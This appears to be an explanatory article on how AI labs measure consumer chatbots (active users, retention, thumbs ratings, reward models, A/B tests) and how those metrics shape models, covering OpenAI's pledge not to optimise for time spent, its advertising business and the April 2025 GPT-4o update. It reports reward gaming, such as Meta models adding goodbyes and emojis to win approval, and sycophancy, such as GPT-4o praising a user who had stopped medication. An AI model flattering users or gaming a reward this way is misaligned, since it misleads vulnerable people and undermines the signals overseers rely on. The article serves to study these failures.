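# What success metrics frontier labs use for consumer chatbots

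## What counts as success for a chatbot, and how does a metric reach the model?

A consumer chatbot is a program that answers ordinary people's messages in plain language. The best known are ChatGPT (OpenAI), Gemini (Google), Meta AI, Copilot (Microsoft), Grok (xAI) and Claude (Anthropic). Each runs on a large language model, a statistical system trained on enormous amounts of text to produce more text. Frontier labs are the companies that build the most capable models. A success metric is a number a company uses to judge how well its product is doing and whether a change made it better or worse.

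Web companies have used such metrics for decades, mostly to decide where to put a button or which headline to show. A chatbot company can also use them to change how the product talks, such as how warmly it answers, whether it ends with a question, and whether it agrees with the user. The choice of metric therefore matters, and OpenAI's August 2025 statement that it does not judge ChatGPT by time spent is worth testing. Testing it first requires a clear account of the competing metrics and how any of them comes to influence a model.

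### Users, visits and minutes

The most common metric is the number of people who use the product in a given period. Daily active users (DAU) is the number of different people who use it at least once on a given day. Weekly and monthly active users (WAU and MAU) are the same count over 7 days and about 30 days. A longer window gives a larger count, because someone who uses the product once a month adds one to MAU but appears in DAU on only one day of the thirty. Headlines often mix the windows. PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Approaches 1 Billion Weekly Active User Milestone* (2026), relaying company data from The Information, put ChatGPT near 1 billion weekly users and Gemini at 950 million monthly users. These figures aren't comparable, because ChatGPT's monthly count can't be lower than its weekly count and is probably much higher.

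*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) explains that OpenAI counts users by email login, or by browser cookie if they don't log in, so one person with two accounts counts twice. The larger weakness of an active-user count is that it gives someone who asks one quick question the same weight as someone who chats all evening.

Dividing the daily count by the monthly one gives a rough measure of habit, which the industry often calls stickiness:

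stickiness = average DAU over the month / MAU

The ratio of daily to monthly users equals the share of days on which the average monthly user uses the product, because adding up daily users over a month gives the same total as adding up each user's active days. A ratio of 60% means 18 days in 30. The ratio can also rise when a product loses users. If a product has 1,000 monthly and 600 daily users, and 100 people who came once a month stop using it, the daily count falls by about three and the monthly count by 100, so the ratio rises from 60% to 66%.

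Retention avoids that trap by following a fixed group from a common start:

retention = members of the group who are active again in a later window / everyone in the group

The later window might be day 7 or day 30. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, a paper from Meta, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) count a new Meta AI user as retained if that person is active at least once between days 8 and 14 after the first day of use. Of all the usage metrics, retention comes closest to showing whether people find a product useful, since those who got nothing out of it mostly stay away. But it takes weeks to measure, and it doesn't distinguish between reasons for coming back, such as need, habit, loneliness or an app that came preinstalled on the phone. It also counts satisfied users as lost if they solved their problem for good and didn't return.

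(Business reporting uses the same word for something else. Net revenue retention compares what existing customers spend now with what they spent before, which is how Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* can give a figure of about 900% for Anthropic. No share of returning users can exceed 100%.)

Time spent is total minutes divided by active users, per day or per session. It measures how much attention a product takes up, which matters a great deal to a company that sells advertising. It is an unreliable sign of a chatbot's quality because slow answers and wrong answers both raise it. A user who has to ask three times stays longer than one who gets the answer the first time. Messages per user is a similar metric. Chatterji and colleagues report 18 billion messages a week from 700 million weekly users in July 2025, or about 26 messages per user.

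"Engagement" can refer to any of these, and the difference is large enough to reverse a ranking. Here is an example with invented numbers:

| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly users | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Users on a given day | 600 | 200 |
| Minutes per user that day | 4 | 30 |
| Total minutes that day | 2,400 | 6,000 |
| DAU / MAU, if the day is typical | 60% | 20% |

A has three times as many daily users as B, but B has two and a half times as many total minutes. Suppose A's engineers make answers shorter and quicker, which cuts the average visit to 3 minutes and draws in 100 more people a day. Daily users rise from 600 to 700, and total minutes fall to 2,100. A team trying to raise daily users would ship the change, while a team trying to raise minutes would reject it. So a company can truthfully say that it pursues daily use without pursuing time spent.

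But the two are not fully independent, because total minutes are daily users multiplied by minutes per user. If A gains those 100 people while visits stay at 4 minutes, total time rises from 2,400 to 2,800 minutes, even though nobody was trying to increase it.

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), from another Meta team, builds the same distinction into its formulas. It describes the models behind the AI characters that people create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. "Engagement breadth" is the average share of periods in a test window in which a user engages at all, similar to DAU/MAU. "Engagement depth" is the total amount of engagement, which could be measured in minutes or messages, divided by the number of users who engaged. The relative size of the two gains varied considerably between models. Version 11 raised breadth by 4.47% and depth by 18.2%,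 while version 14 raised breadth by 8.8% and depth by 11.2%.

### Approval and finished tasks

Other metrics start from what users say about an answer. Most chatbots put a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down button under each reply:

thumbs-up rate = thumbs up / (thumbs up + thumbs down)

Some teams divide positive reactions by all answers instead of only the rated ones, which gives a much lower figure. In ChatGPT, thumbs-up makes up 86% of all thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, according to Chatterji and colleagues. In Meta AI, where users can also leave a heart, Han and colleagues found one on roughly 0.1% of messages. A rate based on so few reactions reflects who chooses to react and when. Nie and colleagues noticed that users tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where pleasantries are common, and to skip it after a clarifying question, even though that question may have made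 the final answer good.

A side-by-side comparison gets round some of the silence. The company shows two answers to the same message and asks which is better:

win rate = comparisons that the new model wins / all comparisons

This isolates the difference between two models better than any usage count. It also records the user's immediate judgment, before they act on the advice or find any mistakes in it.

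Task completion, the number of tasks finished divided by the number attempted, is the metric closest to what users want and the hardest to observe. The company rarely learns whether the landlord replied to the letter a chatbot helped write, or whether the rash went away. It can instead infer satisfaction from the user's next message. Chatterji and colleagues had a language model do this by labeling exchanges good, bad or unknown, and by July 2025 it labeled more than four times as many good as bad. But the model's agreement with human labels was 0.14, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and human annotators' agreement with one another was only 0.20. The four-to-one ratio is therefore weak evidence of user satisfaction.

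People who approve of a chatbot are somewhat more likely to come back to it. In a regression that controlled for how heavily people used Meta AI on their first day, Han and colleagues found that a 10-point higher share of hearts was associated with 8% higher odds of retention. The same difference in thumbs-up was associated with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs-down with 7% lower odds. These modest correlations fit the idea that satisfied users return, but they don't establish that training a model to collect more hearts would increase retention.

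### How a model learns to answer

A language model that has only learned to continue text makes a poor assistant. Companies make it a better one through post-training, or tuning, and the steps are broadly the same across the industry. OpenAI describes its steps in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

Engineers begin by having the model imitate a large set of good answers. Then comes reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and score. The model receives a message and writes several candidate answers. Something has to grade them, and since no staff could read millions of answers, the grader is usually a second model, the reward model. It learns from examples in which people preferred one answer to another. In the standard form, which Nie and colleagues use, it gives each answer a score r, and training adjusts the scores so that

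probability that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If answers A and B have equal scores, people should be equally likely to prefer either one. If A leads by 1 point, people should prefer it about 73% of the time, and if it leads by 2 points, about 88%. Training then repeatedly adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Labs generally combine several rewards. OpenAI lists correctness, helpfulness, safety, agreement with its written rules for model behavior, and whether users like the answer, and says their relative weights shape the result.

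Training yields a candidate, often several. Staff run them through fixed test questions and safety checks, and at OpenAI experienced employees chat with each one to get a feel for it. If a candidate looks good, the company runs an A/B test, an experiment that gives randomly chosen groups of users different versions. Nie and colleagues typically put 10% of traffic in each group, wait a week and compute

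lift = 100 × (average in the test group / average in the control group − 1)

Because assignment is random, a difference larger than statistical error can be attributed to the model. Companies often add guardrail metrics, which must not get worse regardless of how the main metric changes. OpenAI says it uses thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and "usage patterns" in its tests. The last term could include return visits, messages or minutes. Finally, the company decides whether to release the model.

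### Four routes from metric to model

In this sequence, a lab can make a metric part of the reward, use it to choose training data or the candidate to release, or set it as the target that determines what staff work on.

The most direct way for a metric to reach the model is through the reward. Han and colleagues trained a model on a million Meta AI exchanges to predict whether an answer would receive a heart, then added its score to rewards for helpfulness and safety. With helpfulness weighted at 0.7 and safety at 0.3, they tried weights of 0.1 and 0.3 for hearts. Hearts suit this purpose because each one applies to a single answer and arrives immediately. Retention is measured later and is hard to trace to a particular answer. If a user sends 26 messages this week and returns the next, it is unclear which of the 26 answers brought them back. Han and colleagues warn that such long-term signals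 can be much harder to model. A lab could therefore plausibly say that retention plays no part in its reward, but retention could still influence the model through the other three routes.

A metric can also reach the model less visibly, through its training data. In a method called rejection sampling, Nie and colleagues had their models write several answers to messages from real users, scored the answers, and kept the best one as a training example if it cleared a threshold. Two of the scores predicted whether the user would write again within ten minutes and whether the user would give a thumbs-up. The team left both out of reinforcement learning because it judged them too easy to game as a direct reward, but they still influenced the model through the choice of training examples.

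Labs can also use metrics to choose among finished models and among training methods. Nie and colleagues A/B-tested every model update and every promising change of training method. They switched from one reinforcement learning algorithm to another after a test in which the newer one raised engagement breadth by 1.52%.

The fourth route is through the decisions people make about the product, which don't appear in the chatbot's training code. A team with a target fixes the complaints that hurt the target and builds the features that help it. The Meta team, for example, aimed to increase the breadth and depth of engagement. It added image generation, which raised breadth by 1.7%, and then a version in which the model decides on its own to generate an image mid-conversation.

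*CharacterFlywheel* is unusually informative because it documents a large company using all four routes at once in one live product. However, that product is social entertainment, and Nie and colleagues contrast it with assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, whose main aim is to be useful. The paper doesn't establish how far its findings apply to those assistants.

### Why choosing is optimizing

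Choosing which model to release can optimize a chatbot for retention even if no reward model uses retention data. Suppose a lab trains ten candidates without considering retention, and their true 30-day retention rates follow a bell curve centered on 40%, with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. If the lab releases the candidate with the highest retention, it should expect a rate of about 41.5%, because the best of ten random draws is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. If the lab then trains ten new candidates with the same spread around the winner, and continues this way for five rounds in total, it should expect retention of about 48%.

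Selecting for retention also selects for traits that correlate with it. If warmth of tone has a correlation of 0.5 with retention among the candidates, each winner will on average be 0.77 standard deviations warmer than the typical candidate, though nobody chose warmth and perhaps nobody measured it.

Rejection sampling applies the same selection to individual answers. The model writes several, and the one that scores highest is kept. This is usually called training, but Chai Research, which makes entertainment chatbots, applied the selection when the chatbot replies. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes a reward model that rejects low-scoring answers before the user sees them. The aim was to improve retention, and average conversation length served as a proxy for engagement.

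A metric influences a model far more as a reinforcement learning reward than as a way to choose between release candidates, because reinforcement learning grades millions of answers, while a release decision picks from a handful of options every few weeks or months. Noise weakens selection further. If the A/B test results in the example are typically off by 1 point for each candidate, the expected gain per round drops from 1.5 points to about 1.1, though the model still moves in the same direction.

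### When the measure stops measuring

Every metric above is a proxy for something else, usually whether the chatbot benefits people. Proxies tend to fail when a lab optimizes for them. This is usually called Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Elephant in the Room* (2024), a paper on reward models, credits the sentence to the economist Charles Goodhart. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) traces the modern wording to Hoskin in 1996 and many of the ideas behind it to Campbell in 1969 and Goodhart in 1975.

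Among ordinary answers, higher-scoring ones are mostly better. But training searches for any change that raises the score, and some of the changes it finds do not improve the answers. Careful design of the proxy helps only to a point. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) cites a proof that no non-trivial proxy reward is guaranteed to be safe from gaming. Luck can also raise a score without improving the answers. In the noisy version of the ten-candidate example, the winner's measured lead averages about 2.2 points and its true lead about 1.1, so about half of the apparent gain is chance.

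Both Meta teams saw the law hold in production. The twelfth version of the character model beat its predecessor in 70.7% of the reward model's comparisons on user traffic, whereas successful versions had won 50 to 65%. With real users, engagement breadth barely changed and engagement depth fell by 2.9%. The model also used far more emojis. In response, Nie and colleagues now treat a win rate above 65% as a warning.

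In the experiment with hearts, the heavier weight raised hearts by 28%, and the share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%. Users often leave a heart when they say goodbye, so the model learned to say goodbye, sometimes repeatedly to a user who had not finished. It also asked about half as many follow-up questions. Optimizing for approval worked against long conversations in this case, which is one more reason to distinguish between kinds of engagement.

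The Meta team could catch the failure of version 12 because the team's real aim was engagement, which an A/B test measures directly. If a change raises retention but isn't good for users, an A/B test on retention will still show a success.

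## What did OpenAI say it does not optimize for?

In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 4, 2025), OpenAI says that "instead of measuring success by time spent or clicks," it cares more about whether people leave having done what they came to do. It also pays attention to whether they return "daily, weekly, or monthly," which it takes as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. OpenAI expects people whom ChatGPT really helps to want more from it and to subscribe "for the long haul." It adds that less time in the product is often a sign that the product worked, and gives the example of an agent that books a doctor's appointment while the user does something else. The post is short and written for ordinary users, and only a few of its sentences concern metrics.

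By saying "care more", OpenAI ranks time spent below other goals but doesn't claim to ignore it. A company can track time spent as a warning sign without trying to increase it. OpenAI has to record session length to show the break reminders it introduced in the same post. In October 2026 it published figures showing that teenagers spend under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average and that fewer than 2% use it for more than three hours straight, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day*. Technology companies were facing scrutiny over children and chatbots at the time, so low figures reflected well on the company.

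OpenAI does accept return visits as a measure of use, in the sentence right after it rejects another. Whether people come back daily, weekly or monthly is close to what DAU, WAU and MAU count.

The post gives no completion or retention rate, and no target for either. OpenAI also doesn't define what it means for users to have done what they came for, which would be hard for its own examples: preparing for a tough conversation with a boss, making sense of lab results, and untangling one's thoughts when stuck. The conversation with the boss takes place outside ChatGPT, so OpenAI won't normally find out how it went. The post's only mention of training is that OpenAI "changed how we use feedback" after an update earlier that year made ChatGPT too agreeable. OpenAI doesn't explain how it used feedback before or how it uses it now.

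### Four possible promises

The statement could amount to any of four promises. From weakest to strongest, they are:

- Time spent is not a headline metric, meaning the number by which OpenAI's managers judge ChatGPT.
- Time spent is not a training reward, so no reward model scores answers by how long they keep people in the app.
- Time spent does not decide releases, so OpenAI doesn't choose between candidate models by comparing the minutes people spend with them.
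- No measure of use shapes the model at all, whether minutes, messages or return visits.

The August text explicitly supports only the promise about headline metrics, since "measuring success" describes what managers do with a dashboard. The word "optimizing" in the title could also refer to training, but the text doesn't describe a reward or a release test.

The text also counts against the strongest promise, because OpenAI says it tracks return visits and gives a reason to want more of them. OpenAI could track return visits without tuning a model on them. But the "usage patterns" it checks when testing a new model could include return visits or minutes spent, so the promise about releases is also in doubt.

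Even if a lab firmly promised to keep time spent chatting out of the reward, it could still pick training examples by how long they are likely to keep a user talking, much as Meta's character team did.

### The pledge in the advertising principles

OpenAI made the claim more firmly five months later, on January 16, 2026, when it announced that it would test ads in the United States for adults on the free tier and on Go, its $8-a-month plan. OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) sets out five principles for those ads. Under the heading "Long-term value," it states, "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT," and promises to put users' trust and experience ahead of revenue.

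The January sentence drops the comparison with other goals and uses "optimize," a stronger verb than "measure." In machine learning, to optimize for something is to adjust a model until a score for it rises. OpenAI uses the word in roughly that sense a few lines earlier, where it says that answers "are optimized based on what's most helpful to you." If the January sentence uses it the same way, it rules out time spent as a training reward. It should also rule out choosing releases by time spent, since a lab that keeps picking the candidate with the highest score on a metric is optimizing for that metric. This is an inference, because OpenAI doesn't mention releases and "optimize" could also mean only "set as a company goal."

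The sentence covers only time under any interpretation, so OpenAI could try to raise messages per user, daily users or 30-day retention without contradicting it.

When the test began on February 9, OpenAI restated its principles under the same five headings in *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), but left out the line about time spent. The text under "Long-term value" is now about helping people discover products. The post closes with a list of "what will always remain true," which says that answers stay independent, conversations stay private and people keep control. OpenAI repeats those three commitments in a March 26 update and again in May in *New ways to buy ChatGPT ads* (2026). Omitting the line does not retract it, and the February post refers readers back to the January principles. Still, the repeated commitments concern ads and data, and none of them limits how hard OpenAI may push people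 to use ChatGPT.

The March update also shows some of what OpenAI monitors as it expands the ads. OpenAI reported "no impact on consumer trust metrics," few people dismissing ads, and improving relevance. Trust seems to be a guardrail metric here, although OpenAI doesn't say how it measures trust or how large a drop would make it stop. Samantha Jacobson, the company's vice president of monetization partnerships, also emphasized trust at an industry conference in October 2026. In Digiday's *OpenAI would like to remind marketers*, she calls consumer trust "the single most important thing" and says that OpenAI would protect it even at the expense of revenue. Her comments restate the January promise about trust but add nothing to the one about time.

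### What each source of income rewards

A pledge is easier to believe when the company would lose money by breaking it. How far this applies to OpenAI depends on the type of user.

A subscriber pays the same for ten messages a month as for a thousand, but OpenAI pays for the computing behind each one. If an average answer cost OpenAI one cent (an invented figure), the company would keep $5 of the $8 monthly fee from a Go subscriber who sent 300 messages, and lose $1 on one who sent 900. Subscriptions therefore give OpenAI no direct reason to lengthen visits, but they do give it a reason to build habits, because few people keep paying for something they rarely open. In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, OpenAI's chief financial officer writes that as AI systems move "from novelty to habit," usage becomes deeper and more persistent, and that this predictability strengthens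 the economics of the business (Friar, 2026). She reports record highs in daily and weekly active users but gives no figure for time spent.

Subscription income doesn't prove good intentions either. CIPPIC, a Canadian technology-law clinic, argues that a user-funded service makes the most profit by satisfying people just enough to keep them paying.

The shortage of computing power is a better reason to take the August statement at face value. Friar calls compute the scarcest resource in AI. OpenAI's capacity grew from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to about 1.9 in 2025, annualized revenue grew from $2 billion to more than $20 billion, and she believes that more capacity would have brought in customers even faster. For a company this short of compute, idle chat from users who pay nothing only costs money. It limits how many messages they can send, which would be odd if it aimed to keep them in the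 app as long as possible.

Advertising changes that because it lets a company earn money from free messages. OpenAI presents ads as a way to offer people fewer usage limits, and free users who refuse ads get fewer messages a day.

How much OpenAI can earn from a message depends on how it sells the ad space. In the first months, advertisers paid per thousand times an ad appeared (CPM). OpenAI added payment per click in May 2026. According to its help page *Ads in ChatGPT*, advertisers can now aim a campaign at views, clicks or conversions such as a purchase, though they may still pay per click for a conversion campaign. OpenAI suggests starting with a maximum bid of $3 to $5 per click. It runs a second-price auction, in which the winner pays roughly what it takes to beat the runner-up, and weights bids by how relevant each ad is.

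The ads appear below ChatGPT's responses. As ChatGPT writes a response, a separate system looks for an ad to put under it, as Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* explains. Each response to a user who sees ads is thus a possible place for one, and

ad revenue = responses × share of responses that carry an ad × average income per ad shown

For ads sold by the click, the last term is the share of ads that people click multiplied by the price of a click. Suppose people click 1% of ads at $4 a click, and one response in ten carries an ad (the click rate and the share of responses are again invented). Each ad shown earns 4 cents, so the average response earns 0.4 cents. If these figures stay the same, doubling the number of responses doubles the revenue, whether the extra responses come from more visits or from more messages per visit.

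The formula doesn't include time spent. A user who asks five quick questions in three minutes gives OpenAI five places for an ad, compared with one from a user who spends twenty minutes reading a single long answer. OpenAI can therefore follow the wording of its statement about time spent while its ad business gains from every extra message. A chatbot that ends each answer with a question would help that business by prompting more messages.

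The extra messages differ in how much ad revenue they can bring in. OpenAI doesn't show ads near topics such as health, mental health and politics, and its system can reject the winner of an auction if the ad doesn't suit the conversation. People click on ads when they are close to choosing something, so an advertiser may gain more from two minutes of someone comparing running shoes than from the third hour of a lonely person's late-night conversation. This makes ChatGPT's ads less dependent on attention alone than those in a social feed. How much less is hard to tell, because none of these accounts of the ad system includes revenue per message or per visit.

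In August 2025, OpenAI rejected clicks, along with time spent, as a measure of success. Nine months later, it was selling pay-per-click ads and explaining that a click "can be a meaningful signal that an ad was relevant." The two statements are consistent, because the first is about judging ChatGPT and the second about judging ads, but part of OpenAI's revenue now depends on clicks.

Ads are still a small part of OpenAI's revenue. *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that they were bringing in money at a rate of $1 billion a year by August 31, 2026, about a twentieth of the total revenue rate that Friar gave for 2025. But the ad business is growing quickly. In October, ads were running or about to run in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had bought them, according to CNA's *OpenAI expands ChatGPT ads to 26 more countries*. Digiday puts the company's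 revenue target for ads at $2.5 billion. In January, a columnist in Advisor Perspectives (2026) thought OpenAI had a decent chance of keeping its promises about the form of the ads and about personal data, at least in the short term, though the promise about time spent looked harder to keep.

### Hitzig's objection

Zoë Hitzig was a researcher at OpenAI for two years and helped shape how the company built and priced its models. She resigned on February 9, the day the ad test began, and explained why in a guest essay for The New York Times. DT Next's *OpenAI is making the mistakes Facebook made. I quit* contains the full text.

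She doesn't think ads are immoral, and she accepts that AI is expensive to run. But she worries that advertising based on what people have told ChatGPT about their health, relationships and beliefs could manipulate them in ways that nobody yet has the tools to understand. People shared these things partly because they thought they were talking to something with "no ulterior agenda." She expects the first version of the ads to follow OpenAI's principles but doubts that later versions will, because an advertising business gives OpenAI "strong incentives to override its own rules." She cites Facebook, which once promised users control of their data and a vote on its policies, then let both commitments erode under an advertising model that rewarded engagement.

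OpenAI's record on advertising gives her some support. In 2024 its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the combination of ads and AI "uniquely unsettling," according to *OpenAI's New Business Model* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights. The company changed course after internal documents projected a loss of $14 billion by the end of 2026.

Hitzig writes that OpenAI's principles forbid optimizing engagement "solely" to generate more advertising revenue, but that "it has been reported" that the company already optimizes for daily active users, "likely" by encouraging the model to be more flattering. She attributes the point about daily users to press reports rather than to anything she saw at OpenAI, and the link to flattery is her own guess. The Decoder's *OpenAI researcher quit over ads because she doesn't trust her former employer* states both as fact. Her essay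 is therefore weak evidence of which metric OpenAI uses, though it is good evidence of how someone who worked on pricing there sees the company's incentives.

Her version of the principle also differs from the one OpenAI published in January. She uses "engagement," which is broader than "time spent," and adds "solely," which would allow OpenAI to optimize for engagement alongside other goals. If the reports about daily users are right, OpenAI would not have violated the published principle, because daily use is not the same as time spent. Her complaint is better understood as an objection that the principle is too narrow to protect people adequately.

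SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026) also quotes Altman, who was responding to Anthropic's Super Bowl commercials mocking ads in chatbots. He said OpenAI would "obviously never run ads in the way Anthropic depicts them" and defended ads as a way to bring AI to people who can't afford a subscription. In her essay, Hitzig calls the choice between ads and high prices a false one. She proposes that businesses subsidize free access if they use AI for work they once paid people to do, that an independent board have binding power over the use of conversations for advertising, or that a trust with a legal duty to serve users hold their data.

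In an October 2026 technical description of its ad system, OpenAI says that the system that picks ads has its own models and code, and that its choice doesn't feed back into what ChatGPT writes. Search Engine Journal points out that this is the company's own description and not independent evidence. If it is fully accurate, an advertiser's bid can't change ChatGPT's answer to a question about running shoes. Hitzig's concern about engagement is that, over time, managers who need revenue will come to prefer the version of the model that people use more, because revenue depends on use. This could happen even if ads never affect the answering model directly.

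According to the Stellar Moments summary of an OpenAI podcast, the company ranked trust first, then value to users, then value to advertisers, and revenue last. Stellar Moments adds that the real test of this ranking will come in year five, when the ad team has 500 people and quarterly targets.

### Is coming back a fair test?

OpenAI's best defense against the charge that it chases daily use is its August 2025 argument that people return to what is useful. This is a strong argument, because people who get poor answers can easily switch to a free competitor. Some tricks that increase time spent also reduce return visits. For example, an app that pads its answers will gain minutes today but probably lose visits next week. Payment is a stricter test, since subscribers have to find the product worth paying for every month. If a company must track some measure of use, return visits are a much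 better choice than time spent.

Returning to ChatGPT can be a sign that users find it useful, but it doesn't show this, as OpenAI claims, because people also come back out of habit or loneliness. Others may return because ChatGPT remembers their past chats and a rival would have to start from nothing, or because it tells them what they like to hear. In the August post, OpenAI admits that an update had made ChatGPT say "what sounded nice instead of what was actually helpful," and that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognize signs of emotional dependency. A user who depends on a chatbot emotionally may well come back every day, and those visits will count as success in the daily figures.

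## What happens when user approval becomes a training signal?

Users who like being told they are right may come back the next day, and they may also give the answer a thumbs-up immediately. A lab can train on a rating of one answer far more easily than on a return visit. OpenAI trained on these ratings in the spring of 2025 and withdrew the resulting model within days. There is a fairly full public record of how this success metric changed ChatGPT.

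### From a click to a reward

Side-by-side choices suit the standard reward model best. Its formula, known as the Bradley-Terry model, predicts people's choices from two scores. Run backward, it converts their choices into a gap between scores:

r_A − r_B = ln(p / (1 − p))

Here p is the share of people who choose answer A, and ln is the natural logarithm. If 75% choose A, its score should be about 1.1 points above B's. A lab seldom has more than one vote on any pair of answers, though, so it can't work out the scores pair by pair. Instead it trains the reward model on a great many single choices, adjusting it step by step to reduce

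loss = −ln(1 / (1 + e^−(r_chosen − r_rejected)))

If the reward model scored the chosen answer 2 points above the rejected one, the loss is 0.13. If it scored the chosen answer 2 points below, the loss is 2.13 and the correction is much larger. After enough corrections, the reward model can score answers that nobody has rated.

The formula uses only the difference between the two answers' scores, so anything that affects both scores equally, such as the question's difficulty or the user's mood, cancels out.

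Users give a thumbs rating to a single answer, without another to compare it with, so the rating can reflect their reaction to the news as well as the quality of the answer. Someone who learns that their visa application is too late may give an accurate answer a thumbs-down, even though they would have picked it over a vaguer one. A reward model trained on these ratings estimates the probability that an answer will get a thumbs-up, given the conversation so far.

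A lack of feedback is also hard to interpret. Han and colleagues counted every Meta AI answer without a heart as a negative example, although most users who leave no heart have ignored the button. Hearts were so rare that the team raised their share of the training data to 10%, about a hundred times their natural rate. The reward model sometimes gave correct refusals low scores because users rarely reward a refusal, and filtering the training data for such cases barely helped. The reward model was also poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones.

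Raters don't need a strong taste for flattery to produce a flattering model. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) summarizes an analysis by Shapira and colleagues of how a small bias grows. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for training on people's judgments.) If raters lean toward agreeable answers, those answers end up with a higher average score, and training then shifts the model toward them. How far it shifts depends on how hard the lab optimizes. Labs usually penalize a model for drifting away from its starting point, and under the standard penalty the best it can do is

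new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(r / β)

where β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose a model flatters in 10% of its answers, and raters prefer a flattering answer to an equally good candid one 55% of the time. The gap in scores is then only 0.2 points. If all flattering answers share one score and all candid answers another, a penalty of β = 0.1 lets the share of flattering answers rise to 45%. Halving the penalty takes it to 86%.

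These numbers are invented, and the evidence from real models is less clear. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes it as mostly observational. Some kinds of sycophancy grow stronger after this training, but it is often unclear whether the learned reward, the training algorithm or both are responsible.

### Why labs want users' votes

The usual alternative is to pay graders who follow written guidelines. Han and colleagues argue that this trains a model toward the researchers' idea of a good answer, while real users have goals and values that the guidelines miss. For example, a grader can't tell whether a well-written cover letter sounds like the person sending it.

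In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) warn against training on users' ratings, but they acknowledge that these ratings are free, so a lab can keep training without paying for labels, and that they could help a model adapt to each user. OpenAI says ratings are useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

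The ratings are also predictable enough to be useful. Han and colleagues scored the answers of ten versions of Meta's model, none trained directly on hearts, to the same 10,000 prompts. The average predicted score correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts that each version produced in live tests, so Meta could tell before a release how warmly users would react. The researchers caution that a lab shouldn't rely on this score alone, since it mainly measures positive tone.

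OpenAI made a similar shift with GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model for much of 2024 and 2025. *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, a Wall Street Journal article by Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025), describes a move away from professional evaluations and toward signals that include users' one-click feedback. According to the article, the shift helped make GPT-4o sycophantic but also significantly raised daily use.

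Higher use doesn't show that the answers have improved, since people may also return to a model that flatters them. Even so, Altman asked for "better use of user signals" in his December 2025 "code red" memo about competition from Google. The Journal reports that he thinks OpenAI has contained the worst effects of the approach.

### The update of April 25, 2025

OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o since May 2024, all aimed at its personality and helpfulness. Each combined many small training changes that staff had tested separately. The April 2025 update included better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change was a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT.

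Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, an investigation for The New York Times. They report that before the release, engineers built many versions of the update and kept the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety. The engineers then A/B tested these on some of ChatGPT's users. Four employees said that users preferred the responses of one version, which staff called HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

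HH then went to Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, which judges a model by talking to it. A member of the team said HH felt off. It tried too hard to keep the conversation going and praised users extravagantly. Staff set up a Slack channel to discuss the problem.

In OpenAI's own, milder account, some expert testers felt that the behavior was slightly off, while others worried more about changes in tone and style. Sycophancy was not explicitly on the list of things to look for, and OpenAI's release checks included no test for it, although Anthropic had developed one in 2022. OpenAI's managers therefore had to weigh good test scores and happy users against the impressions of a few colleagues. They released HH, a decision OpenAI attributes to the positive signals from users who had tried it.

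The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Complaints started at once. When a user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe," ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects more worrying reports, including one in which ChatGPT praised a user who said they had stopped taking medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before every conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began returning everyone to the previous version, which took about a day.

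That previous version, which staff called GG, was from late March. It was among "the last couple of" updates that Altman said at the time had made ChatGPT too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI kept it because going back further would have lost gains in math, science and coding. A/B tests can miss a gradual increase in flattery because they compare each candidate with the current model, so no single test shows the total change across releases.

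### How a small weight can tip the balance

OpenAI's explanation is that the combined changes weakened its primary reward, which "had been holding sycophancy in check." It adds that user feedback can favor agreeable answers. An example with invented scores shows how this could work. A user asks for an opinion on a weak business plan, and the model writes two answers:

| | Main reward | Thumbs reward |
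|---|---|---|
| Candid answer | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Flattering answer | 0.6 | 0.9 |

If thumbs carry a share w of the total weight and the main reward carries the rest, the totals are

candid = 0.8(1 − w) + 0.4w = 0.8 − 0.4w

flattering = 0.6(1 − w) + 0.9w = 0.6 + 0.3w

The two answers score equally when 0.7w = 0.2, so the flattering answer wins once thumbs ratings carry more than about 29% of the weight. The candid answer leads by 0.72 to 0.66 at a 20% weight but loses by 0.64 to 0.72 at 40%. The candid answer scores higher on the main reward at every weight, and the flattering answer can win without anyone at the lab wanting flattery.

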